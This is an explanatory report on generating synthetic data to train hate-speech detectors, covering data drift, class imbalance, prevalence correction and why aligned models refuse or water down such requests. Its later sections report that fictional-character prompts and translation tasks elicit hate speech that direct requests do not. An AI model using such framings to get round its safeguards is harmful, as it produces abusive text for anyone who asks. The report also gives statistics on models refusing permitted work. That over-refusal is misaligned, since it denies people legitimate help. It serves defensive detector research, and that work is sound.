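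Replacing old examples with new ones also carries a risk, because an insult can come back after a developer has dropped it from the training set. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) tested Persian detectors on 10,000 tweets from 2013 to 2022 and found them weaker on the earlier years. Justen and colleagues, however, saw little loss when they tested classifiers on comments older than the training data, perhaps because newspaper readers keep discussing old stories.

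### Words that keep their harmless meaning

When a word becomes an insult, it usually keeps its old meaning too. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) compiles a historical lexicon of 19 such English words, with 117 meanings between them. "Snowflake" can still mean a flake of snow, and "ratchet" a tool. The paper starts with 21,263 entries from existing lists of offensive terms and keeps words with both a neutral and a derogatory meaning in Wiktionary. Each word also had to occur in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024.

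The filters were too strict for the final number to measure how often words turn into insults. They exclude recent coinages, which could not appear in the old newspapers, and new meanings that Wiktionary's editors have not yet recorded. But the lexicon shows why adding a word to a blocklist is a bad way to shorten the lag. A detector for "snowflake" needs posts about winter as well as insults, so a developer must generate or collect both.

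Franzese and colleagues also describe a bias that affects generators. Language models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been offensive, because most of their training text is recent. To reduce this bias, the researchers gave the model each word's definitions without the word itself. The opposite error is likely when a word becomes an insult after a generator's training data ends, because that data contains only the harmless meaning.

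### What a generator can speed up

If a developer knows what has changed, synthetic data can replace most of the collection and much of the labelling. Developers who generate their training data from a written policy can edit the policy in a day and produce new examples. They still need time to check a sample, retrain and test, and Markov and colleagues' experience with unchecked synthetic text is a reason not to skip the check.

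The generator doesn't help the developer notice the change. Its knowledge stops at its training cutoff, and even a very recent model cannot predict which words people will adopt as insults. Someone has to supply the term and explain how people use it. A generator that can search the web may find an explanation by itself, but only after somebody has written one. *Policy Over Purpose* makes a similar point about detectors: neither a policy fixed in training nor a definition in the prompt updates itself when a word's meaning changes.

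Deliberate misspellings are more predictable. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) cites an experiment in which misspelling abusive words, or putting punctuation between their letters, considerably lowered Perspective API's toxicity scores. Even a simple program can generate thousands of such variants in advance.

A generator probably saves the most time on new topics and targets. The pandemic and the cooking show were public knowledge, so a developer could have described them to a generator before collecting any abusive posts. The generator would already be able to imitate how people insult contestants or blame a minority for a disease, and would need only the new names and circumstances. New topics and targets seem to have done more damage than new slang in the German comments and Waseem and Hovy's tweets.

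Ali and colleagues searched for new slang by starting with 749 known toxic words and finding others used in similar contexts. Human reviewers checked every candidate and rejected 36% as harmless or irrelevant. This method can help people notice new terms sooner, but it needs fresh posts and human review. Ali and colleagues also report that an older detector's accuracy fell from 90% on its original data to 76% on newer posts. Like a fall in F1, this drop could partly reflect a different mix of posts.

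A modest amount of fresh real data is also an alternative to synthetic data. The 1,991 tweets that Florio and colleagues labelled for September matched a much larger old dataset within a month. With three annotators per tweet and ten seconds per judgement, labelling them would take about 17 hours. Such a small effort was enough partly because the researchers had already filtered the tweets by topic, and a third of them, 650, were hateful. Collecting that many hateful examples of a phrase that appears five times a day would take more than four months. To compare the two approaches fairly, a developer could choose a phrase with a known date of first use, then train one detector on generated examples and another on the real posts available by the same day. Both would then label posts written later, including harmless ones that use the phrase.

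## Class imbalance: too few harmful examples, and too few of some kinds

A developer with plenty of fresh examples can still have them in the wrong proportions. Papers on detectors use "class imbalance" for three different problems. Suppose the gardening forum's moderators have labelled 5,000 posts, and only 25 are offers to sell. This is label imbalance, because one label has far fewer examples than the other. Of the 25 sales, 22 offer tomatoes and one offers a spade. This is group imbalance, because the detector sees many sales of one kind and hardly any of another. Fixing one problem can make another worse. If the developers even out the labels by discarding ordinary posts until sales make up half of the training set, they create the third problem, because the training mix no longer matches the forum, where only one in 200 new posts is a sale.

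### Why a detector learns to say "harmless"

Training minimises the average penalty over all texts, so each label influences the detector in proportion to its numbers. Juuti, Gröndahl and colleagues (2020), in *A little goes a long way*, trained detectors on 25 threats and 7,955 other comments from Wikipedia. Imagine a detector that ignores the text and gives every comment the same probability p of being a threat. Its average penalty on this set is

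L(p) = −0.0031 ln p − 0.9969 ln(1 − p).

The average penalty is lowest when p equals the share of threats, 0.31%. It is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.021 at p = 0.0031, so the detector can remove 97% of the penalty without learning to recognize threats. Almost every example pushes p down early in training, since other comments outnumber threats 318 to 1. With batches of 32 comments, about 90% of batches contain no threats.

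Missing threats doesn't lower the penalty, and a detector that separated the two labels perfectly would bring it close to zero. But the penalty can fall by only another 0.021, and the detector has only 25 comments from which to learn how to lower it. In Juuti and colleagues' experiment, BERT labelled every comment harmless in all 30 runs.

The number of harmful examples evidently matters as well as their share. The full dataset has 478 threats and 159,093 other comments, nearly the same ratio as the smaller set, and BERT trained on it found 54% of the threats in the test set, with a precision of 54%. However, the larger set also gives BERT about 20 times as many training steps in each pass, which may account for some of the difference.

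BERT had also learned something from the 25 threats. It gave a random threat a higher score than a random harmless comment 82% of the time, but it flagged nothing because all the scores were below the threshold of 0.5.

### Copies, weights and thresholds

That suggests the easiest remedy, lowering the threshold, which needs no retraining and would have made this detector flag some threats. But a lower threshold doesn't change how the detector ranks texts, and improving the ranking requires changing the training.

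Developers can copy the rare examples or count the penalty for each one several times, which is called loss weighting. Twenty copies of a threat have the same effect on the average penalty as one threat whose penalty counts 20 times. Both methods increase the penalty for calling everything harmless, but neither adds new information. *Extrapolated Markov Chain Oversampling Method for Imbalanced Text Classification* (2025) warns that copying tends to make a model overestimate the importance of the few examples it has. For example, 20 copies of the same tomato sale can make the model react more strongly to the word "tomato".

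Juuti and colleagues compared copying with several ways of producing new text, each time expanding the 25 threats to 500. The table gives the results for BERT. The last column is the chance that BERT scores a randomly chosen threat higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment.

| Threats in the training set | Precision | Recall | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 real ones | none flagged | 0% | 81.6% |
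| 20 copies of each | 49% | 36% | 89.8% |
| Each one, plus 19 copies with a harmless sentence inserted | 36% | 52% | 95.6% |
| Each one, plus 19 new texts from GPT-2 | 15% | 62% | 96.4% |

Copying worked surprisingly well for BERT, probably because it gave the threats more influence during a short training run. Copying did not improve the ranking score of any of the three simpler classifiers in the study, and one classifier's score fell from 92% to 79%.

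GPT-2's texts gave the highest recall, higher even than the full dataset. Juuti and colleagues attribute this to new phrases. Adding the generated texts increased the overlap with a list of offensive words by 260%, compared with 84% for the next-best method. But precision was poor. On a test set with 211 threats and 63,767 other comments, the detector trained on GPT-2's texts caught roughly 55 more threats than the one trained on copies, but raised about 660 more false alarms. Some of the generated texts were probably not threats, since the researchers labelled them all as threats without checking. A higher threshold would remove some false alarms, and the better ranking suggests that this would be worth the extra missed threats. More recently, *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) measured a gain over duplication of about two points in F1 on hateful text.

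Weighting can lose its effect as training goes on. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) gave one label up to 256 times the weight of the other, but networks trained with very different label weights ended up assigning each label to about the same share of test examples. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can keep reducing the penalty by making its scores more extreme, whatever the weights are. For simple linear networks, earlier theoretical work had shown that the final boundary between the labels depends on where the nearest examples lie, not on how frequent they are. If detectors behave similarly, adding an example unlike the existing ones can permanently move the boundary, while copying or reweighting existing examples cannot.

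How much this matters in practice depends on how long training lasts. When Byrd and Lipton tested BERT on identifying paraphrases, the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to lose their effect, but developers normally stop after three or four. A later replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that weighting has an effect early in training that then fades. So weighting can still help a detector trained for the usual few passes.

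Statisticians were creating new examples long before language models could write. The well-known method SMOTE represents each example as a list of numbers and takes weighted averages of pairs of rare examples. With text, the average of two sentences is not a sentence, and the result always lies between examples the developer already has. A language model can write new text that goes beyond those examples. In *The Synthetic Imputation Approach* (2025), GPT-4o writes each new text from five real examples picked at random, with instructions to keep their common ideas but change the structure and content. Without that variation, training on the generated texts leads to overfitting, much as training on copies does.

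### Groups with few examples

Imbalance among the harmful texts has the same effect. If attacks on one group make up 0.3% of them, a detector that misses every one loses only 0.3 percentage points of recall, and its developer is unlikely to notice the failure from the average penalty or the overall F1.

Existing datasets cover target groups very unevenly. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) contains posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network, labelled with the group that each post attacks. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three most frequent groups in *HateXplain* account for 44.4% of the labelled instances and the ten rarest for 2.7%. On average, a group in the top three therefore has about 55 times as many examples as one in the bottom ten. The table gives the comparison of four datasets from *PersonaHate*, the last two of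 which consist of text from language models.

| Dataset | Texts | Groups | Largest group to smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 20,148 | 23 | 894 to 1 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 39,565 | 39 | 12 to 1 |
| HateBenchSet | 7,838 | 34 | about 3 to 1 |
| PersonaHate | 67,452 | 34 | about 1.17 to 1 |

A developer can't always tell from a dataset's documentation which groups it covers. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (2024), a review of hate speech datasets, found that the targets named in a dataset's paper often differ from those in its data, and that class, disability and age get less attention than other identities.

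The active learning that Markov and colleagues used at OpenAI to find more harmful texts left the kinds of harm almost as unequal as random sampling did. Sexual content made up 25.5% of the selected texts and threatening hate 0.67%, a ratio of 38 to 1, compared with about 50 to 1 in the random sample.

It is less clear how much an uneven dataset harms the detector. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, trained BERT on a public dataset and measured its accuracy separately for 15 groups. It correctly classified 81% of the texts concerning Black people, for whom it had 1,580 training examples, but only 41% of those concerning Black women, for whom it had 144. Yet it reached 74% for East Asians, also with 144 examples, and 86% for South Asians, the highest accuracy of any group, with 274. Across the 15 groups, the rank correlation between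 the number of examples and accuracy is only about 0.36.

Some of this is noise, because Shah and colleagues included groups with as few as 25 test texts, where the margin of error is almost 20 points either way. They also point to style, since people attack some groups in words that are rare in the rest of the data, which leaves the detector less to learn from examples about other groups. Style doesn't explain the difference between Black women and East Asians, though, because the overlap in vocabulary was nearly the same for both. The best evidence that the number of examples matters is a direct test, in which accuracy for Black people rose as the researchers added relevant training examples. They also raised accuracy for Black women to 59% without new data, by changing the model so that it estimated whether each word was hateful in context, though overall accuracy fell by one point.

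The mix of targeted groups in a dataset may matter more than its size. Across twelve samples of tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found that detectors did better where the targets in academic datasets resembled the targets of real hate, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance. Twelve samples can't establish a cause, but the result suggests that adding more examples of groups already well represented would help little.

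Group imbalance is the easiest kind to reduce because a prompt can specify which group the generator should write about. Zhang and colleagues had eight language models write about 34 groups, then kept up to 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts for each group. For each of 12 groups on which a small language model did badly, they trained that model on about 2,000 texts about that group alone. Average F1 rose from 28.1% to 55.6%, and training on the whole collection raised it to 79.9%.

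The paper concludes that examples about one group help with others, but the whole collection is more than 30 times larger than the set for a single group. In a fairer test, with a different model and 2,000 texts in every training set, going from one group to 34 raised average F1 by 1.8 points according to the paper's table, and by 0.4 according to its prose. Most of the larger gain from the whole collection could therefore be due to its size. Language models also wrote the test texts for the 12 groups, so the result is weak evidence about hate that people write.

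### The mix in use

Training sets usually contain a far higher share of harmful examples than real traffic does. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) reports that about 29% of HateXplain's posts carry the hate label. About 35% of HaloGuard's corpus is harmful, while the average share in random tweets was 0.7%. The extra harmful examples help a detector learn, but they make both its test results and its scores misleading.

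Take 100,000 posts, of which 0.5% are harmful, and a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,445 | 98,555 | 100,000 |

Precision is 450 / 1,445, or 31%, so more than two thirds of the flagged posts are harmless. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. To reach even 90% precision on the platform without losing recall, it would need a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a twentieth of its current rate.

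The scores need a similar adjustment. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a text is harmful, where π is the prevalence:

odds of harm = [p(text | harmful) / p(text | harmless)] × [π / (1 − π)].

If half of the training texts are harmful, the last factor is 1. A text with a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, is then nine times as common among harmful texts as among harmless ones. On a platform with a prevalence of 0.5%, the last factor is 0.005 / 0.995, or about 0.005. The odds become 9 × 0.005, or 0.045, which is a probability of about 4%. A post needs a score of 0.995 to have an even chance of being harmful. If the share of harmful texts in the training set isn't half, the developer also divides by the odds of harm in that set.

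*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) describes this kind of correction for classifiers whose training data does not reflect the real proportions. The correction needs no retraining. It also keeps the texts in the same order, so applying it and flagging everything above 0.5 is the same as raising the threshold on the original scores to 0.995.

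The correction depends on three assumptions. The scores have to be calibrated, meaning that 90% of the texts scored 0.9 are harmful when the labels are equally common. The developer also has to know the prevalence or estimate it, which work such as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) continues to study. Finally, *Shift Happens* (2021) explains that only the proportions of the labels may change, while the distribution of texts within each label must stay the same. Synthetic data makes this last assumption doubtful, because a generator's hate speech is not a random sample of what people post. A developer who trains on it is safer choosing the threshold on labelled real posts.

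Balancing the data can also fail to help. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* tested it on logistic regression, a simple classifier common in medicine. Balancing did not help the models rank patients by risk, and it made them greatly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome. Juuti and colleagues' results with BERT show that larger models can benefit, at least when they have very few examples.

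### Why harmful text alone is not enough

Synthetic data is therefore best suited to group imbalance, provided that the generator can reproduce the ways people attack those groups. It can also ease label imbalance, but copying harmful examples or giving them more weight already changes the ratio, so the advantage of synthetic data there is variety. It can't fix a mismatch between the training set and real use, and adding only harmful texts to a set that already has too many makes the mismatch larger.

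Adding only harmful texts can raise false alarms in two ways. It raises scores in general, which a higher threshold can correct. It can also teach the detector that particular words are harmful, which a threshold can't correct, because innocent texts with those words now rank above some harmful texts without them. Markov and colleagues' detector labelled the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hate, and they suspected this was because 17 of the 21 training texts with that phrase were hateful. If a developer added 100 hateful texts containing the phrase to improve coverage of immigrants, the hateful share would rise from 81% to 97%, making the phrase an even stronger clue. Adding about 113 harmless texts with the same phrase would make it uninformative.

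At low prevalence, such mistakes quickly cancel out the benefit. In the example of 100,000 posts, perfect recall would catch 50 more harmful posts, but a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5% would flag about 500 more innocent ones.

Markov and colleagues countered the problem with 69,000 synthetic examples, many of them in contrasting pairs. They put a group of people into a derogatory sentence to make a hateful example, then put an object, such as a black blanket, into the same sentence to make a harmless one. Neither the insult nor the group's name is enough to identify hate in such data, so the detector has to learn the combination. Average precision on hateful content in OpenAI's traffic rose from 41.7% to 55.1%, but on very graphic violence it fell from 16.5% to 9.3%. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic then raised the figure for hate to 84.3%, a much larger improvement.

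The harmless texts should preferably come from the same generator as the harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that a detector can learn a generator's quirks instead of the features of hate speech. If everything the generator wrote is labeled harmful, those quirks predict the label perfectly.

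## Why aligned models refuse or write something too mild

Synthetic data can make up for scarce, outdated or unbalanced examples only if the generator writes what the developer asks for. Aligned models often refuse, and when they do answer, the text may be too mild to be useful for training a detector.

### How developers train refusal

A language model learns to write hate speech during pretraining. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) notes that web data contains toxic text and that models reproduce it. Developers then train the model further so that it is unlikely to write such text, but it keeps the ability to do so.

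The simplest way to align a model is to train it on good answers, such as a refusal when the request is for a post insulting a minority. *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how people correct or filter answers to harmful requests, and how the model then trains on the results. This is similar to how the gardening forum's detector was trained, except that the model learns to predict the next word of a good answer instead of a label.

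The next step is usually preference training, which uses comparisons between two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the main model so that its answers score well. A cheaper method, direct preference optimisation, learns from the pairs without a second model. In the safety version that *Addition by Subtraction* describes, the preferred answer, y_c, is a refusal and the rejected answer, y_r, contains the harmful text. For a request x, the penalty is

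L = −ln σ(β ln[π(y_c | x) / π₀(y_c | x)] − β ln[π(y_r | x) / π₀(y_r | x)]).

Here π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, β is a constant that controls how far the model moves from its starting point, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). At first both ratios π/π₀ are 1, so the penalty is ln 2, or 0.69. If the refusal becomes twice as likely and the harmful answer a tenth as likely, the penalty falls to 0.55 with β = 0.1.

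Developers also write rules for how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Such rules help determine which answers earn a reward in rule-based reward modelling, one of the techniques listed by Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) object in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* that providers' rules are often vague and that the organisations using a model can't change them. They also warn that a model asked for "unsafe" examples reflects its provider's idea of what is safe rather than the policy that the detector's developer wants to enforce.

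### Why this training catches detector developers

The penalty above depends only on the request and the two answers, not on who is asking or what they will do with the text. A developer and the organiser of a harassment campaign can type the same sentence, and the model will respond to both the same way. Adding an explanation doesn't reliably tell them apart, because the organiser can add one too.

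A researcher could train a detector on five hundred convincing insults about a minority, and a harasser could email the same insults to people. With many other sensitive requests, a model can help an honest user without producing harmful text, for instance by explaining to a historian how a propaganda leaflet worked. But a detector can't learn to recognise hate speech from a description of it.

Refusal is a kind of classification, and models make some of the same mistakes as detectors. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on detoxification, or rewriting hateful posts in inoffensive language. The models refused 2.7% to 32.5% of these requests, depending on the model and dataset. Refusals were most common for posts from HateXplain, probably because those posts name more social groups. OpenAI's early detector made a similar mistake when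 it labelled "all immigrants" as hate.

### Filters around the model

Companies that host models add their own checks. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three layers: a classifier that can stop a request before or during generation, the model's own refusal, and a filter that checks the finished answer. On a set of harmless requests that are easily mistaken for harmful ones, the classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore caused nearly three quarters of the mistaken refusals. A hosted model's refusal rate describes the whole service, including the provider's checks. An open-weight model on a developer's own computer runs without them.

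Providers also watch how customers use their services. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among the company's tools. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes both automated systems and human review. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that the company may warn, slow down or suspend users it suspects of violations, although a blocked answer does not by itself prove a violation. A developer who sends thousands of requests for hate speech could therefore lose access even if the model answers them.

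### What the providers' rules allow

The usage policies of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention writing harmful text to train detectors. Their closest rules differ in scope. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids generating content that facilitates hatred or hate speech. Anthropic's policy, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy* dates to 12 November 2026, forbids inciting, facilitating or promoting hateful behaviour. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid harassment, intimidation and hate-based violence, but don't list hate speech as such.

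A developer could reasonably argue that training data for a detector facilitates none of these things. Google also allows exceptions on scientific grounds or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, and its *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* mentions academic uses. But these policies govern customers, and a model may still refuse a permitted request because its training determines what it writes. All three companies forbid circumventing their safeguards, and Anthropic exempts only users with prior authorisation. A developer who tricks a model into answering can thus break the rules even if the text would have been acceptable.

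Classifying harmful text is much less contentious than writing it. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose, and the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how to write policies for it. Anthropic exempts content moderation from its restrictions on surveillance and censorship, though not from its rule on hateful behaviour. Google's list of hateful and abusive activities concerns generating and distributing content, not labelling it.

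The rules are also more permissive about transforming text that a user supplies. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the February 2025 version, under which models were to avoid hateful content directed at protected groups. It prohibited transformations outright only for sexual content involving minors, and allowed them for restricted and sensitive material.

Chu and colleagues paired 1,357 harmful texts with nine ordinary tasks, such as translating or summarising. On average, the nine models they tested produced harmful output for 51% of the texts when asked to translate them. Across all nine tasks, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 produced harmful output on an average of about four tasks per text, and Meta's Llama 3 on about 0.2. Chu and colleagues regard such compliance as a failure, because professional translators have a duty to turn down material that could harm the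 public. Under OpenAI's rule, much of it is legitimate. The difference between writing harmful text and transforming it matters a great deal to a developer who already has real hate speech.

A developer who gets the text may still not be allowed to train on it. Anthropic forbids using outputs to train an AI model without prior authorisation, and a detector is an AI model. OpenAI forbids using outputs to train models intended as substitutes for its own models or services. OpenAI offers a moderation service, so a commercial detector could fall under this rule. OpenAI's rule also covers labels, so it could prevent a developer from using an OpenAI model to label a million real posts for a small detector.

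However, OpenAI's policy allows for exceptions in a customer's contract. Its *Business terms* include one for models that mainly classify or organise data, provided that the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. As worded, this would let a platform train a detector for its own use, but would not let a company sell one as a guard model. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* (2025) also refers to a "Permitted Exception" to its ban on competing models. Baracaldo and colleagues name licensing as one of the three main difficulties in generating safety data, and conclude that developers must choose generators whose licences allow it.

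### Three kinds of failure

In an open refusal, the model plainly declines the request. In a disguised refusal, it writes something else instead, such as a disclaimer or a discussion of the topic. Diluted output looks like the requested text but is too mild or generic to count as harmful. If a model had learned to refuse requests for sales posts for the gardening forum, an open refusal would be "I can't help with that". A disguised refusal might be a paragraph on why forums ban advertising, and a diluted output might be "My tomato seedlings are doing well this year".

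Researchers often detect open refusals by searching for stock phrases. This works up to a point because models repeat themselves. Li, Liu and colleagues found that three opening phrases accounted for 93% of the refusals by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. But some answers begin with an apology and then comply, and others decline without a stock phrase. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* compares phrase matching with a judgement of each answer. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by phrase matching and 20.9% by judgement, while Opus 5's was 7.0% by phrase matching and 11.5% by judgement. Phrase matching therefore showed a gap of 25.8 percentage points between the two models, compared with 9.4 by judgement.

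A judge that reads the whole answer can also distinguish degrees of refusal. Li, Liu and colleagues sent 510 problematic requests to nine models and had GPT-4o sort the 4,590 answers into four types:

- a complete refusal
- a refusal that offers related advice or analysis
- an answer that starts as a refusal but then complies
- a full answer

People who checked 500 of the answers agreed with GPT-4o's choice of type 96.4% of the time. The open-weight model Vicuna-7B gave 170 complete refusals and 262 refusals with advice, so counting only complete refusals would have missed most of the requests it declined.

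Searching for stock refusal phrases misses disguised refusals. After removing answers with such phrases, Zhang and colleagues, who built the PersonaHate collection, looked for disclaimers, remarks about being a language model, and passages that discussed hate speech in general terms. This second search caught another 8.6% of outputs, and the share ranged from 0.1% for Gemini to 14.0% for Claude.

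Diluted output contains no sign of refusal, so neither filter can find it. Detecting it requires judging whether the text is actually harmful. Zhang and colleagues used six automated judges and labelled a text hateful if at least four agreed. Baracaldo and colleagues use a guard model that discards every generated request that doesn't violate the written policy. An earlier version of their system had no policy to check against, and for some risks it returned harmless examples without warning. The ToxiGAN paper also describes dilution.

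Text that is too mild can do more damage than a refusal if nobody notices it. A refusal wastes one request, but the mild text enters the training set labelled "harmful" and trains the detector to flag harmless posts. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that a chatbot whose refusals are trained on such data similarly refuses too much. Automated judges reduce the problem, but they are detectors themselves and may discard subtle hate speech that they fail to recognise, which is often the kind a developer most needs.

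### ToxiLab's first stage

*ToxiLab* (2024) shows how much generators can differ. It gave several open-weight models a role, a set of requirements and a few examples, then measured the share of outputs that were valid examples of hate speech. It did the same for political content aimed at public figures. The table gives the results before any retraining.

| Generator | Valid political texts | Valid hateful texts |
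|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | at least 85% | at least 85% |
| Vicuna-13B | at least 70% | at least 85% |
| Falcon-7B | at least 60% | at most 30% |
| LLaMA-13B | at least 85% | at most 10% |
| LLaMA-7B | at least 65% | at most 10% |
| Bloom-7B | at least 60% | at most 10% |
| Gemma-7B | at least 50% | declined to answer |

*ToxiLab* attributes the refusals of Gemma and Bloom to safety alignment. This is plausible for Gemma, since Google trained its chat version to decline harmful requests, but doubtful for Bloom. The research collaboration BigScience built Bloom and released it in 2022 as a pretrained model without refusal training. The later version that follows instructions, BLOOMZ, was trained on ordinary language tasks. Bloom's licence forbids harmful uses but doesn't affect what the model writes.

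The model's lack of ability is a better explanation. A small model from 2022 may have misinterpreted the request or produced text too incoherent to count. Its result for political content doesn't rule this out, because that dataset covers texts with political references, and these are much easier to write than convincing hate speech.

The LLaMA results are also ambiguous because the paper calls these models LLaMA 2 but cites the publication on the first LLaMA. Meta trained the chat versions of LLaMA 2 to refuse, but not the original LLaMA. Vicuna is a LLaMA model further trained on conversations with ChatGPT. Its high score suggests that LLaMA's pretraining supplied the necessary knowledge, and that the other LLaMA models failed because they either refused or followed instructions poorly.

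Baracaldo and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in 2026. Open-weight models had trouble writing malicious requests for some kinds of risk. The team attributed this to missing knowledge, so they added more examples to the prompt. The cause matters because examples can supply missing knowledge, but a refusal may persist however many examples are added. The *ToxiLab* researchers varied both the examples and the requirements, with little success against the refusals.

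Even the successful models wrote repetitive text, and their insults were often blunt. GPT-4, the aligned baseline model, produced more varied and nuanced data, so refusal training evidently didn't stop it from answering. Some output was still too mild after retraining. For example, one retrained model wrote that it wanted to insult the reader but had to stay polite.

### PersonaHate's eight generators

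In a larger comparison, Zhang and colleagues sent the same 155,380 prompts to each of eight generators, asking for a short speech by a fictional character about one of 34 groups. The last column of the table is the product of the other two, which is the share of all prompts that produced hate speech.

| Generator | Usable answers | Share of those judged hateful | Prompts that yielded hate |
|---|---|---|---|
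| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.3% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.1% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.1% | 17.5% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.5% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 71.4% | 15.2% | 10.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 11.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.7% | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 18.7% | 18.6% |

Refusals explain most of Claude's low yield, but not GPT-4o mini's. It gave slightly more usable answers than Qwen but less than a quarter as much hate speech. Counting only refusals would make GPT-4o mini and Qwen look like equally good generators.

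Half of the prompts asked for a positive view of the group, so the overall hate rates understate how often the models wrote hate speech when asked for a negative view. If all the hate speech came from the negative prompts, Llama produced it for about 37% of them, GPT-4o mini for 5% and Claude for 1%. Not all of the remaining answers to negative prompts were toned down, because a character can hold a negative opinion without expressing hatred, and many of the characters came from a general collection with no particular hostility to anyone.

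The figures are also less exact than they appear. The paper gives the same total of 791,283 usable answers before and after its second filter, so it is unclear whether the table includes disguised refusals. Another table gives GPT-4o mini's hate rate as 21.3% for characters based on posts from the forum 4chan and 6.8% for the general ones, but no mixture of those two rates can produce 3.6%.

Compliance rates depend heavily on the prompt as well as the model. When the researchers asked directly, without the fictional setting, the models they tested refused between 96.2% and 100% of requests. HarmAug, a method for training guard models, also met refusals when it used plain requests. Gemma 2 9B gave usable answers to 89.7% of the PersonaHate prompts, but *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on adjusting what models refuse, reports that the unmodified model refused 96% of the hate requests in SORRY-Bench,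 a standard set of unsafe requests.

Generating harmful text can be inexpensive even when many requests fail. The eight generators produced about 110,000 hateful texts for roughly $120 in fees and 40 hours of GPU time, although the automated judging cost extra. Selective refusals are a bigger problem than the expense. When a model refuses the most explicit or extreme requests, the collection is left with milder texts, and more requests of the same kind will not supply the missing ones. Sending more requests would make up for refusals only if every request were equally likely to succeed.

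### Tests of models from 2026

Most of the PersonaHate generators date from 2024, and newer models don't all behave alike. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent requests about biological research to several models, 180 times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6%, while Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused 0.6%. Opus 4.7 even refused 91.7% of the requests the researchers had classed as benign. Its overall refusal rate stayed above 94% when the framing of the requests changed, but one framing raised Nova Pro's rate to 86.7%.

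Anthropic applies special safeguards to biology, so we can't use these results to estimate how often models refuse to write hate speech. They do show that a model's age is a poor guide to how often it refuses, and that the provider can matter more. *C-ΔΘ* reports refusal rates for hate requests, though only for small models. Google's Gemma 3 4B refused 78% of the hate requests in SORRY-Bench, fewer than the older Gemma 2 9B.

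Developers have made some progress in separating harmful requests from harmless look-alikes. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that recent models refused at most 2.8% of the requests in XSTest, an older collection of safe requests that sound dangerous. They still refused 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a harder collection, and 59.7% to 98.4% of those in collections of harmful requests. This progress doesn't help someone building a detector, because a request for hate speech really is a request for harmful text. Models may refuse it more consistently as they get better at recognising harmful requests.

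### Whether a model should comply for defence

The main argument for refusal is that a model cannot check why someone wants the text. A stated purpose is weak evidence because anyone can claim it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people who ask for large amounts of hate speech are building detectors, and that 90% of them explain this while 60% of the others falsely claim the same purpose. Then 18 developers and 48 others give the explanation, so the probability that someone who gives it is building a detector is 27%, up from 20%.

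Explaining a legitimate purpose can even make a model more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of requests from people defending computer systems, found that models refused more often when users said they had authorisation. The paper suggests that models may treat the explanation as a sign that the request is sensitive, or may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often pose as security researchers. Either would also affect a developer who explains that the hate speech is for a detector.

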